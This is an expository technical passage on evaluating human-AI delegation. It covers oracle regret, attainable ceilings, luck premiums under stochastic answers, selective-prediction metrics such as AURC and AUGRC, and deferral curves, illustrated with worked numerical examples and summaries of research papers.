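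Regret also depends on which recorded run the evaluator uses. In *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026), an oracle choosing among three models scored anywhere from 97.4% to 98.6%, depending on which single answer from each model the evaluator kept. The best single model averaged 96.1%, so its regret could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 2.5 points. *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* separates this hindsight oracle from one that chooses the model most likely to succeed on each item, which excludes gains from a weaker model's lucky run. The difference can be small. When Lu and colleagues replaced single answers with majority results over ten runs, the oracle's accuracy on their own benchmark fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%.

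### Three meanings of regret

Outside this kind of scoring, "regret" is often measured against something other than the hindsight oracle. Suppose 1,000 items look identical to a policy. On each one, the AI has an 80% chance of being right and the human a 60% chance, independently. The policy isn't given these probabilities, so it tries the human on 100 items and, once the results favor the AI, sends the AI the other 900. On average the team gets 780 items right.

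The hindsight oracle would get 920 items right, because the human and the AI both fail on the remaining 8%. The policy's regret, in the sense used so far, is therefore 140 items, or 14 percentage points.

In learning-to-defer theory, regret usually means excess risk, which is a policy's expected loss minus that of the best possible deferral rule. That rule uses each party's chance of being right but not the actual outcome. Nalisnick and colleagues call it the "oracle rule", a name that is easy to confuse with the hindsight oracle. In this example, the best rule sends everything to the AI, and the expected number of right answers is 800. The policy's final rule does the same, so its excess risk is zero, although it would still score 12 points below the hindsight oracle.

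Soen and colleagues prove a typical result of this kind for a fixed model and expert. They train a function to score items for deferral and measure how far its training loss is above the minimum. When the loss counts errors, the excess risk is at most a constant times the square root of that distance, so reducing the distance to a quarter halves the bound. Each guarantee applies to one deferral cost and the matching threshold. Even if the excess risk were zero, the gap between the best possible rule and the hindsight oracle would remain unknown.

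Online regret adds up a policy's losses while it is learning. In the example, trying the human 100 times loses an expected 20 right answers. Researchers study how fast this total grows with the number of items, T. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) compares its learner with the best single deferral strategy from a fixed class, chosen in hindsight. The learner gets feedback only on the party it used. Under the paper's assumptions, its expected regret grows no faster than T^(2/3). If the number of items rises a thousandfold, the bound rises a hundredfold, and the bound per item falls to a tenth.

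Saketos and colleagues instead measure regret against the optimal policy for a system that already knows how often the language model is right at each level of confidence. Their experts are always right, but reviews cost money and take time. Suppose an error costs 10, a review costs 1 and there is no queue. At a confidence level where the model is right 90% of the time, accepting its answer and asking an expert have the same expected cost, so neither choice adds regret. At 85%, accepting an answer costs 1.5 on average, so each acceptance adds 0.5 to regret. The optimal policy reviews every answer at that level, at a cost of 1 each, and has no regret by this definition. A hindsight oracle would review only the 15% that are wrong, for an average cost of 0.15 per answer.

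## What a delegator could know in advance

A delegator, whether a person or a program, has to choose before the results are known, unlike the hindsight oracle. It can use only some signal about the item, such as its subject or the AI's stated confidence. Suppose two items look identical to the delegator, but only the AI gets the first right and only the human gets the second right. The oracle scores two out of two, but a rule based on the signal cannot tell the items apart, so it scores one out of two on average, whichever party it picks.

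Regret against the oracle therefore mixes avoidable mistakes with losses that no delegator in the same position could have avoided. The attainable ceiling separates the two. It is the best accuracy any policy could reach using only the information available before it decides.

A delegator can know the AI's confidence in advance if the AI runs on every item, but normally can't know the human's answer. Shihab and colleagues make a similar distinction for language models, between signals available before any model answers and signals computed from the answers, which take more resources to obtain.

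### The best possible deferral rule

Call the signal s. Let A(s) be the AI's chance of being right on items with that signal, and H(s) the human's. If a policy sends a share δ of those items to the human, its expected accuracy on them is (1 − δ) × A(s) + δ × H(s). This can never exceed the larger of the two chances, so the best rule is:

defer to the human when H(s) > A(s)

If the two are equal, either choice will do. Following the rule everywhere gives:

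attainable ceiling = average over all items of max(A(s), H(s))

To score the best fixed allocation, the evaluator averages each party's results over all items and takes the larger average. To score the oracle, the evaluator takes the larger result on each item and then averages. The ceiling lies between these two scores because the evaluator averages each party's results within each group of items that share a signal, takes the larger average for each group, and then averages over all items. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* uses the same construction to define the value of a signal as the largest reduction in expected loss it allows relative to the best constant action.

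Items that both parties get right add equally to A(s) and H(s), so they cancel out. The rule amounts to deferring wherever human-only items outnumber AI-only items. A delegator needs to know each party's accuracy at each signal, but not how often their errors coincide.

Mozannar and Sontag proved a version in which the designer also chooses the AI's answers. The AI should give the most probable label, and the system should defer to the expert when that label's probability is no higher than the expert's chance of being right. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) extends the rule to an expert whose accuracy changes over time, by using the expert's current chance of being right. If a reviewer is right on 60% of items in the morning and 45% by the evening, and the AI is right on half of them all day, the reviewer should take those items in the morning and the AI should take them by the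 evening.

Choosing the wrong party lowers expected accuracy by the difference between A(s) and H(s). *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) derives this for two classifiers, and adds that if running the second has a cost, deferring is worthwhile only when the expected gain in accuracy exceeds that cost. The size of the difference also matters for scoring. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to measures of reliance that count only whether the chosen answer was right, because these treat a near toss-up and a clear misjudgment as the same error.

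### A signal with two values

Suppose the 100 items in the running example come in two types, and the delegator can see the type but nothing else.

| | Type A | Type B | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Only the AI right | 21 | 4 | 25 |
| Only the human right | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Neither right | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| **Items** | **70** | **30** | **100** |
| AI accuracy | 87% | 47% | 75% |
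| Human accuracy | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The best rule assigns type A to the AI, which gets 61 right, and type B to the human, who gets 18 right, so the highest attainable accuracy is 79%. The human is no better at type B than at type A, and deferring to the human on type B helps only because the AI is so much worse at it.

So 4 of the 10 points of headroom are attainable. The other 6 come from the two human-only items in type A and the four AI-only items in type B. Measured against the oracle, the best rule has an allocation accuracy of 83% (29 of 35) and a regret of 6 points, even though no rule using the same information could do better.

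Policy X, with 76 items right, captures 10% of the headroom but 25% of the attainable gain, assuming that it too could use only the type. Of its 9 points of regret, 3 were avoidable and 6 were not.

Guo and colleagues divide the avoidable part further, into the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely and the loss from following it on the wrong items. Their framework is for people who receive AI advice, so their ideal decision-maker has seen both recommendations before choosing one. A similar split works for delegation if the deferral rate is held fixed. Policy X defers 25 items. If the delegator knows only each item's type, the best choice is to defer 25 type B items, which gives an expected 78.3 right answers. Policy X therefore loses 0.7 points by deferring too few items and 2.3 by deferring the wrong ones.

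A charge for human time can remove the attainable gain and still leave much of the headroom. Deferring a type-B item adds 0.13 correct answers on average, which is less than the earlier charge of 0.2 per item, so the best rule based on type defers nothing and the attainable gain is zero. The oracle still gains 8 points over full automation after the charge for its deferrals is subtracted.

More information can't lower the ceiling, but it raises it only if it changes who should take some of the items. Suppose a second clue divides type B into two halves of 15:

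| | First half of type B | Second half of type B |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 5 | 5 |
| Only the AI right | 4 | 0 |
| Only the human right | 1 | 7 |
| Neither right | 5 | 3 |

The AI should now take the first half, and the ceiling rises to 82%. A clue that divided type A into two groups would add nothing if the AI were better at both. Nalisnick and colleagues prove a general version of this for deferral systems whose estimates are right on average within each group they distinguish. Such a system can match the best rule if and only if its groups separate the items the human should take from the rest.

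### Four levels of accuracy

Shihab and colleagues put the reference points in order:

best fixed allocation ≤ best tested policy ≤ attainable ceiling ≤ hindsight oracle

If X is the best policy tested on the example, the four levels are 75%, 76%, 79% and 85%. The first inequality holds only if the tested policies include giving everything to the AI and giving everything to the human, since a policy that chooses item by item can do worse than both. The second requires every tested policy to use only the signal for which the ceiling was calculated.

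They also prove that the ceiling equals the best fixed allocation when the same party is the best choice whatever the signal, and equals the oracle when, for every value of the signal, the favoured party gets right everything that the other does. These conditions rule out two common inferences. A large headroom shows that the parties have complementary answers, but not that anyone could tell in advance which party to pick. A policy's failure to beat the best fixed allocation doesn't show that the signal is useless, because a better policy may still be able to use it.

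Shihab and colleagues study choices among language models, with no human in the pool. Their mathematics also applies to a human and an AI, because it uses only records of who was right and what the delegator could see, but the size of their results may not carry over. They tested eight small open models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on 200 to 300 questions from each of four tests. The best router was a fine-tuned text model that read only the question.

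| Test | Best fixed model | Best router | Oracle | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 87.3% | 88.7% | 97.0% | 14.4% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 65.7% | 68.3% | 93.7% | 9.3% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 66.0% | 67.5% | 86.0% | 7.5% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 60.7% | 63.0% | 91.3% | 7.6% |

The router gained 1.4 to 2.6 points, while the oracle gained 9.7 to 30.7. The router's gains are also uncertain, because the paper's confidence intervals for the best of eleven tested policies include zero on all four tests.

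Nobody knows the highest accuracy a router could reach on these questions. On HellaSwag it could be anywhere from about 68% to 94%, so the table can't show whether the router used its signal badly or the questions contain little evidence of which model will succeed. Some of the shortfall does come from poor use of information. Shihab and colleagues also tried a program that looked at the models' answers before choosing one, which gave it more information than the router had. It reached 89.3% on ARC-Challenge but did worse on HellaSwag and GSM8K than always using the best single model.

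### Answers that are right by luck

Part of the gap would remain even if the delegator knew everything there was to know about an item. Suppose that on each of 100 items the AI is right with probability 0.75 and the human with probability 0.25, independently. On average, the four-way table looks like this:

| | Human right | Human wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | 18.75 | 56.25 |
| **AI wrong** | 6.25 | 18.75 |

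The oracle scores 81.25%, but no policy that commits to one party in advance can expect more than 75%, even if it knows each party's probability of success exactly. The 6.25-point gap comes entirely from items on which the AI happened to fail and the human happened to succeed. If both tried the same items again, this would happen on a different set of items.

*What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* works out this effect for any number of parties. For two, let p be the better party's chance of being right on an item and q the other's. The best choice in advance is right with probability p. If the parties' attempts are independent, the oracle's chance is higher by an amount called the premium:

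premium = (1 − p) × q

The premium is the chance that the better party fails and the other succeeds, here 0.25 × 0.25, or 6.25 percentage points. Averaging p over all items gives the paper's "clairvoyant ceiling", the score of a delegator who knows each party's exact chances on every item. A real signal may not show those chances, so its attainable ceiling is the same or lower.

The paper estimates the premium from archived answers by 11 open language models, which each answered every question 30 times. GSM8K and MATH-500 contain math problems, and GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions.

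| | GSM8K | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 500 | 500 | 198 |
| Clairvoyant ceiling | 99.0% | 87.7% | 82.7% |
| Oracle, if attempts are independent | 99.4% | 91.3% | 87.8% |
| Premium | 0.37 points | 3.54 points | 5.10 points |
| Questions with any premium | 13 | 113 | 73 |
| Average premium on those questions | 14.3 points | 15.7 points | 13.8 points |

A question adds to the premium only if no model always gets it right and at least two sometimes do. The premium is larger on GPQA-Diamond than on GSM8K because 37% of GPQA-Diamond questions meet this condition, compared with 3% of GSM8K questions. Among questions that have a premium, its average size is about the same on both benchmarks.

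The estimates depend on how the answers are graded and on the assumption that the models' chance successes on each item are independent. Other ways of grading the same GPQA-Diamond answers gave premiums of up to 6.6 points. Without the independence assumption, the same success rates would be compatible with any premium from 0 to 7.7 points. Independence seems reasonable for a person and an AI who work separately, because nothing links their luck on a given attempt. Their errors can still overlap across a set of items, since some items are hard for both.

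These formulas, like those of Shihab and colleagues, apply unchanged to a human and an AI, but the premium could be quite different with only two parties. If each party has a 10% chance of being right on an item, the oracle scores 65% with ten parties and 19% with two, while the best choice in advance scores 10% in both cases. A larger pool doesn't always have a larger premium, because an additional model can also raise the score of the best choice in advance. On GPQA-Diamond, the largest premium, 9.6 points, came from a group of six models rather than from all eleven.

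The share of a policy's regret that is due to luck depends on the policy. On MATH-500, a policy that scored 80% would be about 11.3 points below the oracle, and luck would account for 31% of that gap. For a policy that scored 85%, the gap would be smaller and luck would account for 57% of it. The premium is 3.54 points in both cases, so it is clearer to report it in points than as a percentage of regret.

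Luck can also be a small part of the gap between the best router and the oracle. When Lu and colleagues used majority results, about 93% of that gap remained.

One recorded answer per party on each item isn't enough to separate luck from skill. Every estimated chance of success is then 0 or 1, so the estimated premium is always zero. Repeated answers are easy to get from an AI, but a person who sees the same item again may remember the first answer.

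### What only the human can see

Deferring to the human can improve accuracy because real AIs don't make the best possible use of their information, or because the human knows something the AI does not. If neither were true, the AI would already give the most probable label, and no other answer based on the same information could be right more often. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) illustrates the second reason with a chest X-ray, where the AI sees only the image but the doctor may also have the patient's medical records.

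Private information makes the doctor more useful but also makes deciding when to use the doctor harder for a program. Suppose the program can't distinguish between 100 X-rays, and the AI is right on 70% of them. The doctor is right 90% of the time for the 50 patients whose records are informative and 40% of the time for the other 50. The program has only the doctor's average accuracy of 65% to go on, so it gives all 100 cases to the AI and gets 70 right. A delegator who knew which records were informative would send those 50 cases to the doctor and get 80 right, assuming the AI is equally accurate in both groups.

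Nalisnick and colleagues prove that this kind of loss disappears only when the private information never changes which party is the better choice. If the doctor in the example were right 75% of the time even without informative records, the program would defer all 100 cases and lose nothing by not seeing the records.

The attainable ceiling therefore depends on who is delegating as well as on the items. A doctor who decides which X-rays to hand over can use the records, and could reach 80% in this example knowing only that the AI is right on 70% of such images. In other cases the program has the advantage, because it has access to the AI's confidence and the doctor doesn't. Two delegators with the same regret against the oracle may differ greatly in how well they used what they knew.

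### Delegating by category

*Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) models a person delegating to a machine that has access to different features of each situation. Situations that look the same to the person form a category, and the person must delegate all of a category or none of it. The person knows how well each party does on average in each category and chooses whichever does better.

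Even this ideal delegator misassigns some cases, both among those it hands over and among those it keeps. The two types in the 100-item example work like such categories. A delegator who sees only an item's type gives the AI two items that only the human would get right, and keeps four that only the AI would get right.

Greenwood and colleagues are mainly interested in what this means for building the machine. Their worked example has 16 equally likely cases, arranged in rows and columns. The person can see which row a case is in, and the machine can see which column. The correct action is a number, and the loss is the squared error.

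| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| **Row 2** | 0 | 8 | 40 | 0 |
| **Row 3** | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| **Row 4** | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |

The person's best action is the average of the row, which is 12 in rows 1, 2 and 4 and 40 in row 3. A machine built to work alone would use the column averages of 14, 12, 40 and 10. The person does better by giving this machine rows 1, 2 and 4 and keeping row 3, where the person is always right. But the machine does worse in some of the cases it is given, such as row 1, column 1, where the correct action is 8 and the person's 12 would have been closer than the machine's 14. The person can't keep that case without keeping the rest of the row, where the machine does better overall.

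Row 3 also distorts the machine's averages, although the machine never handles it. A designer who expects the person to keep row 3 can leave it out, which changes the machine's actions to about 5.3, 2.7, 40 and 0. The average losses for the two designs are:

| | Machine working alone | Person and machine together |
|---|---|---|
| Machine built to work alone | 202 | 54.5 |
| Machine built for delegation | 268 | 5.3 |

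The person alone has an average loss of 204. The second machine would do worse than either the first machine or the person if it handled everything, but the team's loss with it is only about a tenth of the team's loss with the first. Greenwood and colleagues prove that this difference can be arbitrarily large. In a family of examples with two rows and two columns, the team's loss with the best stand-alone machine grows without limit, while its loss with the best delegate stays at 1/8.

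An attainable ceiling is therefore specific to one AI. An organisation that picks the AI with the highest accuracy on its own may get a lower ceiling for the team than a less accurate AI would allow, even if its users delegate as well as they can.

Finding the best machine to delegate to means deciding which categories it should serve, and each additional category doubles the number of combinations. Greenwood and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no method can solve every case efficiently unless P = NP. They do give efficient methods for some special cases. In one of these, the correct action is the sum of a part that depends on what the person sees and a part that depends on what the machine sees, and the features vary independently.

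A designer could instead release a general-purpose machine, observe where people use it, rebuild it for those categories and repeat. No round worsens the team's results, but the process can stop at a design that is not the best. In one example with four human categories, it settles on a machine that serves two of them, while the best machine serves only one of the other two and takes nearly opposite actions. In simulations where the correct action was a linear function of independent features, the repeated redesigns approached the best result as the number of features grew.

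## Coverage-accuracy curves when the AI may decline to answer

Some systems delegate based only on the AI's confidence. The AI answers an item if its confidence reaches a threshold and declines otherwise, which is called selective prediction or selective classification. Researchers usually score such a system on the AI's answers alone. This requires no human answers, so it takes much less work than filling in the four-way table.

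### Sweeping the threshold

Each threshold gives one value of coverage and one of selective accuracy:

selective accuracy = right answers given ÷ items answered

To trace the whole curve, an evaluator sorts the items by the AI's confidence, from highest to lowest, and lowers the threshold step by step. The AI in the 100-item example gets 75 items right. It might get 19 of its 20 most confident answers right, then 18 of the next 20, then 17, 16 and 5.

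| Coverage | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Selective accuracy | Perfect ordering | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19 | 1 | 95% | 100% | 5 points |
| 40% | 37 | 3 | 92.5% | 100% | 7.5 points |
| 60% | 54 | 6 | 90% | 100% | 10 points |
| 80% | 70 | 10 | 87.5% | 93.75% | 6.25 points |
| 100% | 75 | 25 | 75% | 75% | 0 points |

Declining to answer can greatly improve an AI's accuracy on the cases it does answer. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, plot the curve for a network that sorts small photographs into 100 categories. The network was wrong on about 29% of all the photographs, but on only about 6% of the half it was most confident about.

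### The perfect-ordering bound

The "perfect ordering" column shows the best that any confidence score could do with the same 75 right answers. A perfect score would rank every right answer above every wrong one. For an AI with overall accuracy a, at coverage c:

highest possible selective accuracy = 1 if c ≤ a, and a/c if c > a

The AI can answer up to 75 items without a mistake. If it answers 80, at least five answers must be wrong, so its accuracy can be at most 75/80, or 93.75%. The AI in the table gets 70 of its 80 answers right, or 87.5%, which is 6.25 points below that bound.

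In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) use the bound to rule out impossible accuracy targets. They gave eight small language models the clinical findings of real patients and asked for a diagnosis. On the rarest diseases, no model's first answer was right more than 4.6% of the time. Even a confidence score that ranked every correct answer first could therefore reach at most 46% accuracy at 10% coverage, so a target of 50% would require a more accurate model.

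A confidence signal can fall far short of the best possible accuracy. Exomiser, a diagnostic tool that clinicians use, was right on 13.3% of these cases, so the bound on accuracy at 10% coverage is 100%. The better of two confidence signals, the gap between the scores of the top two candidates, reached 29.0%. The top candidate's score alone did not reliably select the cases Exomiser got right. Jiang and colleagues also prove that nobody can tell which of the two signals will work better without some correct answers to check them against.

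### Why real curves fall short

In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) call the shortfall the selective-classification gap. They prove that, with high probability, the gap measured on a test set is at most the sum of five terms.

| Term | What it measures | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes noise | Uncertainty that remains even for the best possible model | Cleaner or repeated labels, if the labels are the problem |
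| Approximation error | How far the model is from the best possible one on the items it answers | A more capable model |
| Ranking error | Accuracy lost by answering the wrong items | A confidence score that orders items better |
| Statistical noise | Chance variation in a finite test set | More test items |
| Optimization and shift | Imperfect training, and differences between training data and real use | Better training, or adapting the model to the new data |

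Suppose the AI has a 90% chance of being right on each of 50 items and a 60% chance on each of another 50, and no model could do better. Its overall accuracy is again 75%, and the bound at 50% coverage is 100%. The best possible confidence score would select the 50 easier items, for an expected accuracy of 90%. A score that selected 30 easier items and 20 harder ones would reach 78%. A better ordering could remove 12 points of its 22-point gap to the bound, and the other 10 come from luck.

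The five terms do not divide the gap in this way. In the example, ranking error is 12 points and Bayes noise is 22, because Rabanser and Papernot measure noise on the items the AI answers. The terms add up to 34 points, well above the true gap. They are useful for finding possible causes, but they can't show each cause's share of the gap.

Calibration adjusts an overconfident AI's confidence scores so that, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. If the adjustment keeps the items in the same order, the AI answers the same items at each level of coverage, though at a different confidence threshold, so the curve doesn't change and the gap remains.

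Temperature scaling, the most common method, is a partial exception. It divides the model's raw scores for every label by the same number before converting them to probabilities. This preserves the order of the items when there are two labels, but can change it slightly when there are more, because the top probability also depends on how the rest is split among the other labels. Rabanser and Papernot tested temperature scaling on three image classifiers and found that it made confidence much more accurate but left the gap largely unchanged. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks reduced the gap most, because averaging can reorder the items.

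Calibration can still matter for delegation. The best deferral rule compares the AI's chance of being right with the human's, so miscalibrated confidence can result in the wrong one handling an item, even when the AI's confidence correctly ranks its answers by how likely they are to be right.

### One number for the whole curve

Curves often cross, so researchers summarize each one by the area under it. They usually plot risk, the share of answers that are wrong, so a smaller area is better. Number the n items from most to least confident, and let Eₖ be the number of wrong answers among the first k. The area under the risk-coverage curve is:

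AURC = (1/n) × Σ (Eₖ / k)

A low AURC can come from an accurate model or from a good ordering. As *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) points out, the same value of 0.05 could belong to a model with a 5% error rate and random confidence, or to a much less accurate model with perfect ordering (its error rate would be about 30%). Geifman and colleagues therefore subtract the area that perfect ordering would give. For a model with error rate r, this is approximately:

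perfect-ordering AURC ≈ r + (1 − r) × ln(1 − r)

The difference, called excess AURC or E-AURC, equals the selective-classification gap averaged over all levels of coverage.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, propose a different area. Their generalized risk divides the wrong answers by all n items, including those the AI declined. At 80% coverage, the AI in the example gives 10 wrong answers, so its selective risk is 10/80 (12.5%) and its generalized risk is 10/100 (10%). The area under the generalized risk-coverage curve is:

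AUGRC = (1/n) × Σ (Eₖ / n)

On a small test set, how the area is measured matters. In *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, Kuboyama (2026) joins the points of the curve with straight lines, which lowers this sum by r/(2n), and notes that the choice of method can change which model scores better. The figures below also use straight lines.

AUGRC depends on only two properties of the AI, its accuracy a and its AUROC. Here, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one:

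AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a × (1 − a) + ½ × (1 − a)²

In the example, AUROC is 0.82 and AUGRC is 0.18 × 0.75 × 0.25 + ½ × 0.25² = 0.065. The table compares the three summaries, with errors treated as evenly spread within each group of 20 items.

| | The example | Perfect ordering | Random ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| AURC | 0.102 | 0.034 | 0.250 |
| E-AURC | 0.068 | 0 | 0.216 |
| AUGRC | 0.065 | 0.031 | 0.125 |

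E-AURC does not fully remove the effect of accuracy. When confidence contains no information and the ordering is random, E-AURC is 0.216 for this AI but 0.049 for one that is right 95% of the time. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* therefore divides E-AURC by its value under random ordering. The normalized version is 0 for perfect ordering and 1 for random ordering, and in the example it is 0.31.

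### How much a confident error should count

Traub and colleagues' main objection to AURC is that a few confident errors can dominate it. An error at position k affects every point on the curve from k onwards. At the confident end, AURC divides it by a very small number of answers:

weight in AURC = (1/n) × (1/k + 1/(k+1) + … + 1/n)

weight in AUGRC = (n − k + ½) / n²

With 100 items, an error on the most confident item counts 7.3 times as much in AURC as an error on the 50th most confident. With 10,000 items, an error on the most confident item counts 14 times as much as one on the 5,000th. In AUGRC, the ratio is about two in both cases. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) derives the AURC weight for infinitely many items as −ln(1 − G), where G is the item's confidence percentile. This weight grows without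 limit as G approaches 1.

As a result, a model can be more accurate than another and order its answers better by confidence, yet still have a worse AURC. Suppose two models each answer 20 items, ranked from most to least confident. The first is wrong on its most confident item and its three least confident ones. The second is wrong on the items it ranks 12th to 16th.

| | First model | Second model |
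|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 75% |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.195 | 0.106 |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.060 | 0.081 |

Traub and colleagues found the same kind of reversal between two methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The method with better accuracy and better ordering had the worse AURC because of a few high-confidence errors among its 446. The photographs it got wrong with high confidence were ambiguous or wrongly labelled, so AURC may magnify flaws in the labels. Across six datasets and 13 confidence scores, replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three methods on five of the datasets.

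This is a good argument against using AURC to rank methods in general, but confident errors matter more if the AI will answer only a few items. If the two models in the table answered just their five most confident items, the first would score 80% and the second 100%. Traub and colleagues accept selective risk as the right measure at a known threshold, and suggest leaving out of AUGRC any levels of coverage that will never be used. An organization that already knows its coverage can compare selective accuracy at that coverage.

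AURC is still widely used. Rabanser and Papernot discuss AUGRC but report E-AURC, and *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) describes AURC as a popular summary. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) extends AURC to DS-AURC, for systems with two confidence scores and two thresholds. Several pairs of thresholds can then give the same coverage. DS-AURC uses the pair with the lowest risk, so it is never worse than ordinary AURC, and the paper describes it as an optimistic bound.

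Zhou, Gruber and colleagues (2026), some of whom had earlier analyzed AURC's weights, make a criticism close to that of Traub and colleagues. In *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration*, they argue that AURC gives extremely large weights to confident items whose relative order often means little. They propose an alternative that concentrates on less confident items, but it is a loss for training models, not a new evaluation score.

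### What happens to the declined items

All of these curves can be drawn without knowing who handles the declined items or how well. Generalized risk comes closest to a team score, because it divides by all the items. But it counts a declined item as free of error, so it matches the team's result only if the human never makes a mistake:

team accuracy = 1 − generalized risk − share of items declined and then answered wrongly

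At 80% coverage in the example, 1 minus the generalized risk is 90%. The AI gives 70 right answers, and the other 20 come from assuming that a human correctly answers every question the AI declined.

Some researchers make this assumption explicit. Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, study software that sends some online comments to human moderators. Their "oracle-model collaborative accuracy" counts every comment a moderator reviews as correctly handled, which they call a simplifying assumption. They write it as:

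collaborative accuracy = AI accuracy + share reviewed × share of reviewed items the AI had wrong

In the example, this is 0.75 + 0.20 × 15/20, or 90% again. Malinin, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2022), in *Shifts 2.0*, draw an equivalent curve by replacing the AI's least certain answers with the correct ones.

The assumption is probably least realistic for the items the AI declines because it is uncertain. Kivlichan and colleagues found that sending moderators the comments the AI was least certain about worked better than sending those it rated most toxic. But they also note that people can disagree about whether a comment is toxic, and such comments may be hard for both the AI and the moderator.

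In the 100-item example, the human gets 40% of the AI's errors right and two-thirds of the items the AI gets right. If those rates hold for the 20 declined items, the human gets about 9 of them right and the team scores 79%, not 90%. Even with perfect ordering, there would be a gap. At 75% coverage, the AI would answer only the 75 items it gets right and pass on all 25 of its errors, of which the human would get 10 right. The team would score 85%, the same as the hindsight oracle, while 1 minus the generalized risk would be 100%.

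*Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (Chatterjee, Purver and colleagues, 2026) shows that handing uncertain items to a fallible second party can lower accuracy, although the second party in this study was another model. The main classifier judged whether Slovenian news articles were positive, negative or neutral about a given person or organization. It was wrong on 90 of the 216 test items where it was least confident, about twice its overall error rate. Correcting all 90 would have raised accuracy on the full test set by 4.2 points. Giving all 216 items to a second classifier instead fixed 24 errors but turned 59 right answers into wrong ones, which lowered accuracy by 1.6 points. A language model that could see the first classifier's prediction fixed 11 errors and introduced 9.

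*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi et al., 2021) found, using camera-trap images, that people did significantly better on items the AI declined when they knew it had deferred but did not see its prediction. The paper therefore recommends measuring the team's accuracy with human participants.

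## Deferral curves: team accuracy against the share sent to the human

A deferral curve plots the human-AI team's accuracy on all items against the share of items the human handles. Unlike a selective-accuracy curve, it counts the human's answers on the items the model declines.

### Building the curve

The evaluator needs the complete four-way table and a deferral score for each item. A higher score means the policy more strongly favours sending the item to the human. The score might be the AI's uncertainty or an estimate of how much better the human would do than the AI.

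1. Give every item a deferral score.
2. Sort the items from the highest score to the lowest.
3. Send the first k items to the human and the rest to the AI.
4. Record the deferral rate, k/n, and the team's accuracy over all n items.
5. Repeat for every k from 0 to n.

In the earlier notation, where hᵢ and aᵢ are 1 if the human or the AI is right on item i:

team accuracy after k deferrals = AI accuracy + (1/n) × Σ (hᵢ − aᵢ) over the first k items

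Each human-only item raises the curve by 1/n, each AI-only item lowers it by 1/n, and each tie leaves it level.

In the 100-item example, the AI is right on only 5 of its 20 least confident answers. Suppose the human gets 9 of those 20 right, and the other discordant items fall as in the table below. Deferring the least confident items first, 20 at a time, gives this curve:

| Deferral rate | Only the human right, in the last 20 sent | Only the AI right, in the last 20 sent | Team accuracy | Random deferral | Oracle |
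|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | – | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 20% | 6 | 2 | 79% | 72% | 85% |
| 40% | 2 | 5 | 76% | 69% | 85% |
| 60% | 1 | 6 | 71% | 66% | 85% |
| 80% | 1 | 6 | 66% | 63% | 80% |
| 100% | 0 | 6 | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The endpoints of the curve do not depend on the scores, because the AI handles every case at a deferral rate of 0% and the human handles every case at 100%. Curves for two scoring methods applied to the same human and AI can therefore differ only between the endpoints.

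Sending a random share δ of the items to the human gives, on average, a straight line between the endpoints:

random deferral accuracy = (1 − δ) × p_A + δ × p_H

In the example, the line loses 0.15 points for every extra point of deferral. A useful score has to stay above it.

Many curves, like the one in the table, rise and then fall. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested chains of AI models that look for false or unsupported statements. Each model defers the items it is least confident about to the next. For three types of error, accuracy peaked when the first model deferred 20–30% of the items. For another type, every tested deferral rate above zero lowered accuracy.

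A policy without scores, such as Policy X or a person who hands over whatever looks hard, produces a single point instead of a curve. To draw the person's curve, a researcher would also need to know which items the person would have handed over next.

### The oracle's curve

At every deferral rate, the oracle sends the human the best possible set of items. It starts with the 10 that only the human gets right. Each adds a right answer, so the curve climbs from 75% to 85% with a slope of 1. The 65 ties come next, and the curve stays at 85% until the deferral rate reaches 75%. The last 25 items are those that only the AI gets right. Sending each one to the human loses a right answer, so the curve falls with a slope of −1 to the human's 60%.

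Let q_H be the share of items only the human gets right and q_A the share only the AI gets right. Then:

oracle accuracy at deferral rate δ = p_A + min(δ, q_H) − max(0, δ − (1 − q_A))

Warren and Dras (2025), in *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence*, define an "oracle deferral curve" with the same order of gains, ties and losses. They study cascades, in which a small language model passes some questions to a larger one, so the larger model takes the human's place. They add the curve because a perfect score is often impossible with the two models at hand, and plain accuracy doesn't show how much better the deferral choices could have been.

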